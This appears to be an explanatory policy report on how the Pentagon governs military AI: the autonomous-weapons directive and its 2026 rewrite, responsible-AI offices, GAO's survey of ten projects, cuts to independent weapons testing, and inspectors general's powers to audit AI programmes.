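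Software also changes much faster than a missile, so a targeting program might need a new senior review several times a year. It is hard to say where one such system ends, because the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps each run their own version of the project to link sensors and weapons, some on top of Maven, and drone makers supply their own control software. CSIS does not explain how a review would deal with this. In its paper, CSIS mostly argues for fielding the coordinating software quickly, so it might not welcome the delay that its definition could cause.

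Just Security favours a smaller change that clarifies the current categories. The Pentagon would first specify how tightly an operator must define a "specific target group". When the tank formation scatters before the drone swarm arrives, it is unclear both how to classify the drones and whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible if they then attacked unlawfully. A stricter definition would reclassify some semi-autonomous weapons as autonomous, which would subject them to senior review.

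The Pentagon would also have to decide where AI agents belong. The company Scale AI has described "agentic warfare", in which AI systems would plan, test and carry out multistep tasks and propose courses of action to commanders. Just Security says it is unclear where this would fall under the directive. It also accepts much of the reasoning behind the CSIS proposal, since it expects that individual weapons may become parts of a larger network and that most of the autonomy may no longer lie in the weapon itself.

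Keeping the categories has a diplomatic advantage. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade without agreeing on a definition, and Just Security argues that common rules will be even harder to reach if governments lack coherent definitions of their own. CSIS itself had concluded before the 2023 revision that the directive needed an update but not a broad rewrite. The Pentagon and the congressionally chartered National Security Commission on AI shared that view.

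Under the smaller change, sharper definitions of weapons would still leave out a program that only recommends targets. The word "agent" could also cause new confusion. CSIS's *Lost in Definition* notes that companies use "agentic AI" for anything from a simple chat assistant to a system that acts for long periods without supervision, and that this ambiguity undermines military testing.

The Pentagon could close much of the gap without deciding whether Maven is a weapon. It could extend the directive's testing duty, but not its senior review, to software that recommends targets. Testers could run the software on old images for which analysts know the right answers, count how often it marks a civilian building as a target, and give the result to the officers who use its recommendations. This testing would not overload the senior officials, and it would apply even when a person approves every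 strike.

### The rewrite

On 5 June 2026, the White House issued NSPM-11, which ordered an update of the directive. The defence secretary had 90 days, until about 3 September, to issue the new version and must have it reviewed every year to keep up with AI. It must ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and be consistent with the memorandum's four pillars, which require both faster adoption and rigorous testing. The order does not mention human judgement, senior review or decision-support systems, so the Pentagon could comply by making the directive either stricter or looser.

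A yearly review can help keep the policy current. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology can be outdated six months after officials write it. But a munition that takes three years to develop could face one set of rules at its first senior review and another before fielding. The urgency is also debatable, since Michael Horowitz told NOTUS that the 2023 version was meant to be adaptable to new technology.

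Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democrat and former marine, worried that a 90-day rewrite would leave too little time for analysis. On 12 June he put six questions to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, and asked for answers by 26 June:

1. How will the new directive prevent friendly fire from autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, or from the recommendations of decision-support systems?
2. Has the Pentagon assessed whether adversaries want to use incidents with autonomous weapons to cost the United States its bases and overflight rights in allied countries?
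3. How is it balancing rapid adoption against the risk that adversaries manipulate these systems to cause friendly fire or civilian harm?
4. What safeguards protect civilians in the countries that host American forces?
5. Has it briefed allies about autonomous weapons that it fields in their territory or moves through it, and how often?
6. Who is responsible for limiting civilian harm from these weapons and from decision-support systems, and does the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the Pentagon body that develops them, have dedicated staff for this?

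Two of the six questions concern decision-support systems, which the current directive does not cover, so a full answer would have shown whether the Pentagon planned to change that. None of the questions is about how many weapons have gone through senior review or whether the rewritten directive will still require it.

NOTUS reported that Gallego had not heard back about a week after he sent the letter, though his deadline had not yet passed. It is unclear whether Hegseth answered later.

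No revised directive appears to be public as of early December 2026, three months after the deadline, and the reason is unknown. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have approved a new text without releasing it, though that would break with its practice, since it released both the 2012 and 2023 versions. NSPM-11 did not suspend the existing rules in the meantime, so the 2023 text appears to remain in force.

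Small wording changes in a new version of the directive could matter a great deal. The 2023 text requires testing regardless of how a service buys a weapon, and deleting that phrase would affect many cheap drones. An amendment that let officials waive the senior review for reasons other than urgent military need could make the review optional in practice. The defence bill that a Senate committee approved in 2026 would limit the Pentagon's freedom to make such changes by writing some of the testing rules into law.

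### Who promotes autonomous weapons and who reviews them

While the rewrite was due, Hegseth reorganised the offices that buy and develop drones. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), a memorandum of 29 June, created a single manager for most uncrewed and autonomous systems, including smaller drones, uncrewed boats and ground vehicles, and the AI software that controls swarms. The manager reports to the deputy secretary. The memorandum tells the rest of the department that "speed of execution is paramount". DefenseScoop's *Hegseth realigning DOD’s scattered unmanned and autonomy work under new drone boss* reported that a Pentagon spokesperson would not say, when the job was announced, whether anyone held it even temporarily.

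The manager decides when programmes in the portfolio may move to the next stage of development and when a system is ready for mass production. The manager also oversees operational testing, sets safety certification standards and may stop the fielding of any system as far as the law allows. The under secretary for policy still leads autonomy policy, but must coordinate policy on uncrewed systems with the manager. This coordination presumably covers much of the rewrite of Directive 3000.09.

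On 30 September, Hegseth announced a still larger change: the Autonomous Warfare Command, a planned military command under a four-star officer, with powers similar to those of a military service (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Hegseth said it would "fuse procurement with operations at scale", so that the people who fight with drones also have a large say in buying them. The Pentagon wants the command to start work by 1 October 2027 but needs legislation from Congress to establish it. An internal memorandum of 30 November set 7 January 2027 as the deadline for sending the president a candidate for commander (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). According to the memorandum, if Congress does not pass the legislation, the defence secretary can delegate powers he already has.

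The officials who promote autonomous weapons are now largely the same ones who review them. The June memorandum set up an executive board to direct and advise the manager. Its members include the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the under secretaries for research and for acquisition, three of the four officials who take part in the senior reviews. The deputy secretary, who can waive those reviews, chairs the board. The memorandum does not name the fourth official, the under secretary for policy, as a member, but the deputy secretary may add others.

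Some of this overlap already existed, because the research and acquisition under secretaries helped to develop and buy the weapons they reviewed. It also has some benefits. Reviewers who follow a programme from the start may notice a flaw while it is still cheap to fix, and a manager who would take the blame for a drone that kills American soldiers has good reason to test it. The memorandum does not mention Directive 3000.09, so any one of the reviewing officials can still refuse approval. But an official who has spent a year on a board helping to speed up a drone programme may find it awkward to then reject the drone.

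Independent testing would be the natural check on this manager, but it is weakest for the weapons the manager controls. The portfolio excludes existing major acquisition programmes, whose test plans DOT&E must approve. For any smaller programme outside DOT&E's oversight, the person responsible for delivering a drone quickly also oversees the tests that determine whether it is ready.

The manager also has considerable influence over what outsiders learn. The memorandum allows the manager, once given the necessary authority, to decide which information about the portfolio is classified. The manager leads the Pentagon's dealings with Congress on these programmes, and the heads of other parts of the department must coordinate with the manager before discussing the systems' design, testing or production with members of Congress.

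## Can the Pentagon's own responsible-AI offices enforce its principles?

Directive 3000.09 covers weapons, but the Pentagon also has a looser set of rules for all its AI, including the software that ranks targets and the language models on classified networks. These rules began with five ethical principles, which the defence secretary adopted in a February 2020 memorandum. AI must be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable.

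"Responsible" means that staff exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care", wording that the Department of Defense repeated in 2022. Neither the principles nor the directive defines "appropriate". "Equitable" calls for deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias. A system is traceable if staff understand the technology and can audit its methods and data, and reliable if it has well-defined uses and its developers test it for them throughout its life. A governable system can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people can switch it off if it behaves in ways they did not intend. Operators would want a system that might be misaligned to be governable, but the principle includes no test for whether a system is.

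### Six tenets and 64 tasks

In May 2021 the deputy secretary, Kathleen Hicks, issued a memorandum with six "foundational tenets" for putting the principles into practice:

- **Governance:** the department and each of its components set up bodies and procedures for oversight and accountability.
- **Warfighter trust:** training, testing, real-time monitoring and feedback give the people who use AI good grounds for relying on it.
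- **Product and acquisition lifecycle:** programme offices manage an AI product's risks from design and purchase through to use.
- **Requirements validation:** the formal requirements for an AI system, which state what it has to do, incorporate responsible AI.
- **Responsible-AI ecosystem:** the Pentagon works with universities, companies and allies on shared norms.
- **AI workforce:** the Pentagon trains and keeps people who can do all this.

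The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway* followed in 2022. It broke the tenets into 64 "lines of effort", such as developing tools or setting up processes, and assigned each to an office. According to GAO, the CDAO writes the guidance, and the military services and defence agencies find the staff to carry it out. The Pentagon had formed the CDAO that year by merging four organisations, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General (2024).

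The tenets have less force than a department instruction, which is a formal rule that assigns duties to particular officials and remains in force until the department changes or cancels it. An inspector can hold a programme office to a numbered paragraph of an instruction. Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's 2026 review of these policies, said in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that the tenets are only a memo indicating what the department thinks its components should implement.

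A memo can still be an effective order if it specifies who must act, what they must do and by when. In May 2025, Hegseth used one to remove most of the staff of the Pentagon's independent testing office, naming the officials responsible and giving them seven days to send out the notices. The responsible-AI tenets, by contrast, set broad aims and leave each component to work out what they mean for a particular system, so a programme manager can ignore them without missing a deadline or needing a waiver.

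### GAO's survey of ten projects

A Senate committee asked GAO, in its report on the fiscal 2025 defence bill, to examine how the Pentagon was implementing and overseeing its responsible-AI guidance. GAO published its findings, *Artificial Intelligence: Actions and Opportunities to Implement Responsible Use in DOD*, on 14 October 2026. It surveyed ten components and asked each about one AI project. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), they were five military services (the Army, Marine Corps, Navy, Air Force and Space Force), two commands (Cyber Command and Special Operations Command) and three agencies (the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency). The projects included automatic target recognition and agentic AI.

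The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), and GAO's case summaries include information up to March 2026.

| Subject | Answers from the ten components |
|---|---|
| Risks in operational use | 6 had identified some; 4 had not |
| Requirements that match the six tenets | 4 had none |
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | 7 expected it; 3 did not know |
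| Oversight bodies | 9 had set them up in guidance or begun to |
| Oversight activities | 7 had taken steps to set them up in guidance |

The four projects in this table that had found no risks may be more worrying than the six with known risks, because officials are supposed to identify risks under the policy. Any program that recognises targets or processes surveillance performs badly in some conditions, so an office that reports no risks may have a very simple system or may not have looked hard enough yet. Czyz told NPR that some of the projects were at an early stage.

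The answers on requirements matter more, because contractors build to the written requirements and testers test against them, so a tenet left out of the requirements has little effect on the product. Suppose the requirements for a target-recognition program specify how many launchers the system must find per hour but do not require it to show the operator how confident it is. The contractor has no duty to build a confidence display, and the testers have no reason to fail the program for lacking one.

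Monitoring shows whether a system that passed its tests still works. A program trained to recognise rocket stores in summer photographs could make many more mistakes in snow, or after the enemy starts parking its launchers in barns. Regularly comparing the program's suggestions with what analysts later confirm would reveal the decline. Otherwise, the first sign may be a strike on the wrong building. The tenets call for real-time monitoring, but three officials did not know whether anyone would make such comparisons for their projects.

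A Marine Corps respondent reported that the Pentagon's responsible-AI tools were not available in the classified environment. An Air Force respondent said that suppliers' proprietary models came with too little information about their data, algorithms or characteristics, which makes the principle of traceability very hard to apply. Both problems may matter more now than at the time of the survey, because the Pentagon is putting more commercial AI on its classified networks.

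GAO warned that its findings do not generalise to the whole department. The Pentagon had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026, so the survey covered under 3 per cent of them. If GAO had drawn its ten projects at random, three "don't know" answers would be consistent with a true share of anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. But it took one from each component, regardless of how many the component had, so this range is only illustrative. Officials were also describing their own projects, and one who says a system will have continuous monitoring may only hope that it will.

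The survey shows that the Pentagon's internal process let some projects go ahead without requirements based on the tenets, four years after the deputy secretary issued them. Its ten cases cannot show how common such gaps are or whether the riskiest systems have them.

### Three people and a council without a charter

The CDAO's Responsible AI Division is supposed to help components with these problems. CDAO officials told GAO that the division's task was to speed up adoption by building trust through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring, while also "streamlining policy/regulatory barriers". The division therefore had to strengthen some checks and remove others, and the officials' description includes no power to stop a project.

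It also has very few people. A 2023 memorandum authorised ten positions, including an AI ethicist, but the division had filled only three by February 2026. That is an average of one person for every 126 of the 378 known uses of AI. The components do most of the work, so the division does not have to review every system, but officials in the survey said better access to people who know the guidelines would help them apply the policy. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026), GAO did not identify the seven empty posts, so it is unclear which skills the division lacks.

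CDAO officials thought the division was unlikely to fill the vacancies during the restructuring that followed the CDAO's move to the research under secretary's office. They also told GAO that the true number of AI uses was probably higher than 378 and that they were seeking more information. The department's lead office for AI policy therefore lacks a complete list of the systems its policy covers.

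The main forum for sharing solutions, the Responsible AI Working Council, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide effort on AI risk management. Officials from four components told GAO that during those months they had problems that collaboration could have helped with. The Air Force was building its own governance structure and had trouble learning how other components had done it. The council was also not meeting during most of GAO's survey, so some of the uncertainty in the answers may reflect an unusually bad period. It has since resumed meeting, but it has no charter defining its duties or how often it meets, and GAO warned that it could lapse again.

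The 2022 plan is behind schedule too. In April 2026, CDAO records listed 29 of the 64 lines of effort as incomplete, so about 55 per cent were finished. Bureaucracy Times reports that the Pentagon's targets were 56 per cent by the end of fiscal 2024, 76 per cent by the end of fiscal 2025 and 84 per cent by the end of fiscal 2026. The department was therefore still just short of its 2024 target some 18 months after the deadline. GAO also found that the CDAO counted completed tasks but had no measure of how well responsible AI was working.

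GAO recommended that the CDAO give the council a charter defining its roles, responsibilities and meeting schedule, and address the division's workforce needs. The Pentagon agreed to both recommendations by email. A GAO representative told NPR that the Pentagon had carried out neither by 22 October, though only eight days had passed since publication.

GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out older recommendations on AI collaboration and the AI workforce, which were still open in May 2026. One of the workforce problems, which GAO reported in December 2023, was that the department could not fully identify which of its people and positions belonged to its AI workforce (Defense One, *Who is an AI worker?*, 2023).

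A charter and seven more staff would make the division a better adviser but would not let it reject a system, because the 2022 plan leaves execution to the components. The Pentagon could make a few of the tenets enforceable by putting them into an instruction. For example, it could require every programme office to write down who will monitor its system after deployment. An inspector could then check for the document, and a manager who did not know would have to find out before fielding the system.

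### The independent testers

DOT&E, the office that oversees operational tests of weapons, has a much stronger legal position. Congress created it in 1983, after scandals over weapons that had failed in the field, such as the M16 rifle in Vietnam. The director reports to the defence secretary and to Congress, not to the services that buy the weapons.

In operational tests, ordinary troops use a weapon under conditions close to combat. Before DOT&E approves a test plan, it checks such things as the enemy tactics simulated and the number of trials. From the results, it judges whether the weapon does its job and whether troops can operate and maintain it. It also uses "live fire" tests, with real munitions, to assess whether the weapon survives hits and destroys its targets. By law, a major programme may not go into full production until it has completed operational testing and the director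 has reported on it. The director cannot veto a weapon that does badly, but the secretary and Congress receive an unfavourable report.

Hegseth's 2025 Department of Defense order, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and ended its contractor support. He argued that an internal review had found redundant functions that the law did not require and that slowed weapons delivery, and he put the savings at more than $300 million a year. Former senior defence officials quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* said the cut could get weapons to troops faster but risked losing critical independent oversight.

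A year later, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) examined the effects. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reported that the office had gone from 126 authorised civilian positions, 106 of them filled, to 30. It may have recovered slightly since, because the positions in a GAO table add up to 45 for January 2026, though that table also gives a lower starting figure, 89. The table lists air, naval, land, space and cyber teams, but no separate team for AI or autonomy.

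The staff who assess individual weapons told GAO that they now each had more programmes, or programmes in unfamiliar fields, with gaps in areas such as electronic warfare. They thought this made troops more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. When the support contract stopped, they lost access to test data for about two months because a contractor managed the database. They also lost some of the secure rooms where they work on classified programmes.

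These officials have an interest in the size of their own office, and they warn of a risk rather than point to a defect the office missed, which would be stronger evidence. But the effects they describe are very plausible. A tester who knows ships but not machine learning could confirm that a test took place without noticing that every test image came from the same desert.

The number of programmes the office oversees also fell, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some had ended or merged with others, and the office decided that others no longer needed its oversight. Coverage is especially thin for "middle tier" programmes, which use a fast route for prototypes and quick fielding that avoids much of the normal acquisition process. In February 2026 the office's list included 15 of about 110 of these programmes, according to a letter from members of the armed services committees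 that Senator Warren's office (2026) released in August. DOT&E staff told GAO that the services could use this route to avoid some operational and live-fire tests. The route suits AI software and cheap drones because they become outdated quickly.

Outsiders can also now see less of the office's work. By 31 July 2026, all its unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website. When a report is classified or restricted, the law requires an unclassified version to go to Congress, and the lawmakers argued that Congress also meant the public to have one. The Pentagon says the cuts to the office save money, Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*.

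The budget may fall further. The Department of War requested $112.4 million for operational test and evaluation in fiscal 2027, down two-thirds from $336.1 million in fiscal 2026. The defence policy law for 2026 requires the secretary to request enough for the director to fulfil the office's legal duties, so the administration is in effect saying that a third of the 2026 amount is enough. Congress had not passed either of the main defence bills for 2027 when the Congressional Research Service reviewed them, so the cut was still a proposal.

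### Speed and "imperfect alignment"

Hegseth gave his reasons for these priorities in a strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026. In it, the Department of War (2026) commits itself to becoming an "AI-first" fighting force and starts seven "pace-setting projects", each of which must have a first demonstration within six months. One, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to attacking it. Another project gives three million military and civilian staff access to commercial AI models.

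Several of the memorandum's orders affect the internal checks directly:

- The CDAO must arrange for the newest AI models to reach users within 30 days of their public release.
- Officials must eliminate "blockers", a category that includes test and evaluation and certification as well as contracting and hiring.
- A monthly Barrier Removal Board, set up by the research under secretary, may waive any requirement that is not in a statute.
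- The CDAO must bring all existing AI policy into line with the memorandum.

The board could apparently set aside the ethical principles, the tenets and most of the Pentagon's testing policy for a particular project, because they are not statutes. Read literally, the memorandum could extend this power to Directive 3000.09, which it does not mention. The board cannot set aside the duties that Congress gave DOT&E. It also cannot set aside NSPM-11's requirement that agencies test their AI, because the president's orders outrank the secretary's.

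The strategy also changes what "responsible AI" covers. Under that heading, it bans models with "ideological 'tuning'" that interferes with truthful answers, and models whose suppliers restrict lawful military uses. The heading does not cover monitoring, testing or the ability to switch a system off. The 2020 principles remain in place, but an office that must align its guidance with this memorandum has little reason to push a programme to follow them.

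Hegseth justifies the urgency by claiming that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He does not define alignment, and he may be referring to misaligned AI or, in the common bureaucratic sense, to disagreement among offices. NPR quotes him making the same point in a speech at SpaceX, along with a complaint about "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years", which fits the bureaucratic sense. To move faster, he accepts more risk either from the AI itself or from skipping the discussions in which someone might object to it.

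Serious arguments support his view. An army that spends two years perfecting a tool may lose soldiers in the meantime to an enemy with a cruder one. Field use also reveals faults that no test range would, and the memorandum calls for feedback from operators within days. Releasing early and fixing later is sensible for an assistant that drafts supply requests, because a clerk reads the draft and a mistake wastes only a few minutes.

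The same approach is much harder to defend for software that recommends targets, because a mistake may kill people before anyone reports it. The strategy applies one rule about speed to both kinds of system. It also includes no estimate of either risk, though the balance between the two surely varies by system.

People who favour more testing dispute that it slows the military down. The Pentagon itself argued in its 2022 implementation plan that responsible AI builds trust, overcomes hesitancy and so speeds up adoption. Officers who have seen how often a program is right will use it sooner than those who have to guess. GAO shares this view. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) describes 13 recommendations GAO made in December 2025 for updating the Pentagon's testing policies so that troops would get weapons faster. GAO favours practices such as bringing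 in testers early, but the policies for the acquisition routes that take most of the Pentagon's weapons spending largely left them out. By August 2026 the department had not acted on any of the 13 recommendations, according to the lawmakers' letter.

This argument is strongest for testing that starts early and continues through development. A single large trial at the end can delay a finished product, and Hegseth is right that some procedures take too long. Trust is also an imperfect measure of success, since officers may quickly adopt a flawed program if its output sounds confident and nobody has shown them its errors. But faster testing needs more testers and better access to data, and the Pentagon has cut its independent testers and left most of its responsible-AI posts empty. The January strategy directed components to use special hiring and pay powers to recruit AI talent, so a lack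 of legal authority to hire probably does not explain the vacancies.

The department also collects better evidence about speed than about safety. The strategy requires monthly reports on how quickly the pace-setting projects deploy their systems, and it bases future funding mainly on measures of use and effect on the mission. If a programme manager delays a release to investigate a strange result, the delay will show in the next month's figures. The CDAO has no comparable measure of trustworthiness that would credit the manager for finding a fault.

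## What can inspectors general see, and who can stop them?

The Pentagon offices that test AI and set its rules answer to officials who also want the systems delivered. Inspectors general are partly independent of those officials. The Inspector General Act of 1978 (5 U.S.C. 401–424) covers the Pentagon's inspector general. Separate statutes cover the inspectors general of the CIA and the Intelligence Community. The Intelligence Community's inspector general works in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (DNI) and can examine programmes across the spy agencies. The president appoints all three with the Senate's consent.

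### Access without the power to give orders

An inspector general works under the "general supervision" of the agency head, but section 403 of title 5 of the U.S. Code normally bars the head from blocking an audit or investigation. If the Pentagon's inspector general wants to know how well a program ranks targets, the office can open an evaluation and ask for the files without waiting for a complaint.

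Section 406 of the U.S. Code gives inspectors general timely access to all records and other materials "available to" their agency. Another law can limit that access only if it expressly refers to the inspector general. Inspectors general can also subpoena documents and data from companies and people outside the government, and a federal court can enforce the subpoena. The Pentagon's inspector general can also subpoena outside witnesses to testify, after giving the attorney general seven days' notice.

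Inspectors general cannot subpoena federal agencies or employees. They have to ask for information, and if an official unreasonably refuses, the remedy under the Act is to report the refusal to the head of that official's department. For example, in its *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026), a memorandum of 29 June, the Department of War Office of Inspector General asked the officials concerned to name two contacts within five days, one who knew the department's AI policy and one who was a senior executive, general or admiral.

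The intelligence inspectors general have stronger rights to question people. Under section 3033 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, the Intelligence Community's inspector general must have access to any employee of an intelligence agency or its contractors. Classification alone does not justify withholding a document, even one that belongs to a compartment, a group of secrets open only to listed people. Employees who refuse to cooperate can lose their jobs, and companies can lose their contracts.

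None of the three can order a change, stop a system or cut its budget. They make recommendations, which under the Inspector General Act go to the agency head and the congressional committees of jurisdiction. The agency head has six months to decide how to respond to an audit report, and the agency must finish acting on that decision within a year of the report. If the agency misses the one-year deadline, the inspector general lists the unfinished work in each twice-yearly report to Congress until the agency finishes it.

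That can take a long time. The June 2026 evaluation was meant to establish the status of recommendations still open from five earlier reports, the oldest from August 2023. A recommendation has more force when someone else takes it up. An armed services committee can write it into the annual defence bill, and a secretary may prefer to fix a fault before Congress reads about it.

### How the defence secretary can halt an audit

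The Pentagon is an exception to the rule that agency heads may not block audits. Suppose its inspector general decides to audit the software that ranked a warehouse as a target, and the auditors need the intercepted radio messages and the plan of attack. Section 408 of title 5 of the U.S. Code then works as follows:

1. The audit comes under the secretary's "authority, direction, and control", because it requires access to intelligence and sensitive operational plans. The same applies to counterintelligence, to certain criminal investigations, and to anything else whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security.
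2. The secretary may forbid the inspector general to start, continue or finish the audit, to see the information, or to issue a subpoena. The secretary must first determine that this is necessary to preserve national security interests.
3. If the secretary does this on 10 March, the inspector general has 30 days, until 9 April, to inform the armed services committees and other committees of Congress.
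4. The secretary then has another 30 days, until 9 May at the latest, to send the committees the reasons.

The clause gives the committees no way to restart the audit, so they would have to use their other powers, such as their influence over the Pentagon's budget.

The DNI has a similar power over the Intelligence Community's inspector general, and section 3517 of title 50 of the U.S. Code gives the CIA director a similar power over the CIA's inspector general.

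| | Defence secretary | DNI | CIA director |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects covered | Operational plans, intelligence and other listed secrets | Any | Any |
| Required finding | Necessary to preserve national security interests | Necessary to protect vital national security interests | Necessary to protect vital national security interests |
| What the official may stop | Audits, investigations, access to the information, subpoenas | Investigations, inspections, audits, reviews | Audits, inspections, investigations, subpoenas |
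| Notice to Congress | Inspector general within 30 days; secretary's reasons within 30 more | Director's reasons within 7 days | Director's reasons within 7 days |

There is a case for such a power, because every audit means more people know a secret, and auditors who ask questions during an operation take up the time of the people running it. But the secretary can forbid an audit, not just postpone it, and the listed subjects cover much of the AI that civilian rules exempt. Nearly any audit of a targeting program, for example, requires access to intelligence.

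The Pentagon's slower notice is also poorly suited to AI models, because Hegseth wants them to reach users within 30 days of release. By the time the committees receive the secretary's reasons, the Pentagon may have replaced the model the auditors wanted to examine.

The statutes do not require anyone to publish these notices, and the directors may classify theirs, so the public has no regular count of how often officials use the power. A count would also miss informal pressure, because a secretary who persuades an inspector general to drop an audit has issued no formal prohibition to report. An inspector general who expects a refusal may also pick an easier subject.

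### Complaints of "urgent concern"

Employees and contractors of intelligence agencies can report an "urgent concern" to the intelligence committees of Congress through an inspector general. An urgent concern is usually a serious or flagrant abuse, violation of law or deficiency in an intelligence activity. The term also covers false statements to Congress about such an activity and reprisals against someone who reported an urgent concern, but it excludes differences of opinion about public policy.

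Suppose an engineer at an NSA contractor discovers that a translation model regularly mistranslates harmless phone calls as containing threats, and that managers know but have kept quiet. Section 416 of title 5 of the U.S. Code lets the engineer complain in writing to the Pentagon's inspector general or to the Intelligence Community's. If the engineer goes to the NSA's own inspector general instead, that office must pass the complaint to the Pentagon's within seven days.

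Once the engineer confirms that the complaint is meant for Congress, the inspector general has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible and then sends it to the agency head. The agency head has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees and may add comments. Congress should receive the complaint within about three weeks of the engineer's confirmation.

An engineer's complaint can stall before it reaches the congressional committees. An inspector general may have trouble judging whether a model's errors are a serious deficiency or the engineer merely disagrees with managers about an acceptable error rate. If the inspector general does not find the complaint credible, or passes it on inaccurately, the engineer may contact the committees directly. But the engineer must first notify the agency head, through the inspector general, and then get and follow the head's instructions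 for doing so securely. The law sets no deadline for those instructions, so an agency head can block direct contact by not replying.

The agency head can also withhold a complaint that the inspector general has found credible. In 2019 the acting DNI, Joseph Maguire, initially withheld one about President Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president, although the inspector general had judged the complaint credible and urgent. Congress partly addressed this problem in 2022 by giving inspectors general sole authority within the executive branch to decide what counts as an urgent concern. However, the statutes still do not expressly let employees go directly to the committees when the inspector general has handled a complaint correctly but the agency head withholds it. Courts may not review the actions of either the inspector general or the agency head.

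If the agency head stays silent, the engineer still has one option. Anyone who has filed such a complaint may tell members of the intelligence committees, or their staff, that it exists and when it was filed. The committees can then ask for it, though they would not know what it was about.

The U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which the Senate intelligence committee reported in May, would let employees contact the committees if no instructions arrive within seven days. It would amend the CIA's and the Intelligence Community's statutes, but not the section that governs complaints to the Pentagon's inspector general. The NSA engineer would therefore have a good reason to complain to the Intelligence Community's inspector general instead.

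Congress already widened the route in other ways in December 2024, when it extended section 416 to former employees and contractors, for problems that arose while they worked there. It also protected people who properly give an inspector general classified information they were not cleared to see, such as an engineer who comes across a fault in a neighbouring programme.

The urgent-concern procedure covers only intelligence activities. An Army tester who finds a fault in a drone's recognition software can still complain to an inspector general, and the law prohibits reprisals for doing so, but the procedure's deadlines for informing Congress do not apply.

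### The dismissals of January 2025

On 24 January 2025, four days after taking office, President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general. Each received the same two-sentence email, which gave "changing priorities" as the reason (Boone, 2025, *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump*). The Pentagon's inspector general, Robert Storch, was among them (Shane, 2025, *VA, DOD oversight questioned after Trump inspector general firings*).

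The Act does not appear to limit a president's grounds for removing an inspector general, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congress’s Authority to Limit the Removal of Inspectors General*. But the president must give both houses of Congress "detailed and case-specific reasons" in writing at least 30 days beforehand (quoted in Congressional Research Service, 2025). Congress tightened this rule in 2022 because Trump had removed two inspectors general in 2020 and explained only that he had lost confidence in them, The Washington Times (2025) reported.

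Storch and seven others sued. In September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes wrote that Trump had violated the Act but declined to reinstate them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025). Reyes reasoned that losing 30 days of work was not irreparable harm. The president could also lawfully dismiss them again if he gave Congress notice and reasons, as the news site PYMNTS explained. Their claim for back pay had to wait for a Supreme Court decision on Trump's removal of a Federal Trade Commission leader.

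The Supreme Court has since decided that case. In November 2026 an appeals court was weighing disputed removals at two other agencies in light of the ruling (Birle, 2026, *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling*). It is unclear how the decision affects the inspectors general. Even if they win their back pay, under Reyes's reasoning the notice rule can delay a dismissal by a month but not prevent it.

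In autumn 2025, Hegseth also moved to change how the Pentagon handles complaints to inspectors general. He told senior officers on 30 September that the process had been "weaponized" and promised to end anonymous and repeat complaints. Newhouse (2025) reports in *Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about inspector-general independence* that lawmakers from both parties and good-government groups said his moves, and others by OMB director Russell Vought, would discourage whistleblowers and weaken inspectors general.

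The administration's position has some merit, since inspectors general belong to the executive branch, for which the president answers to voters, and a slow investigation can stall the career of an officer who did nothing wrong. Critics reply that Congress created inspectors general to tell it things that presidents and secretaries may want to keep quiet. Mark Greenblatt, a dismissed Interior Department inspector general and former chair of the inspectors general's council, called the firings unlawful and "deeply troubling" (Greenblatt (2025), in *District Court Ruling on Dismissal of IGs*).

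Anonymity is especially important in secret AI programmes, where so few people may know about a fault that a complaint reveals who made it. The Inspector General Act already bars inspectors general from revealing an employee's identity without consent unless disclosure is unavoidable, but this offers less protection to someone who must first give their name to a superior's office.

The Pentagon office continued its work on AI after the dismissals. It issued a classified evaluation of one intelligence agency's use of Maven in February 2026 and began its follow-up on older AI recommendations four months later. It would be much harder to detect whether the dismissals led the office to avoid certain subjects. An inspector general whose predecessor was fired by email has an obvious reason to be careful about audits that could anger the president, but that isn't evidence that anyone has dropped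 one.

### Can auditors examine a model?

The access laws do not mention model weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it responds. Their general wording probably covers weights in most cases. Suppose the Pentagon's inspector general wants to check the language model that summarised the evidence against the warehouse. If the Pentagon has a copy of the weights and the logs of what officers asked, both are materials "available to" the department, and the auditors are entitled to them unless the secretary intervenes.

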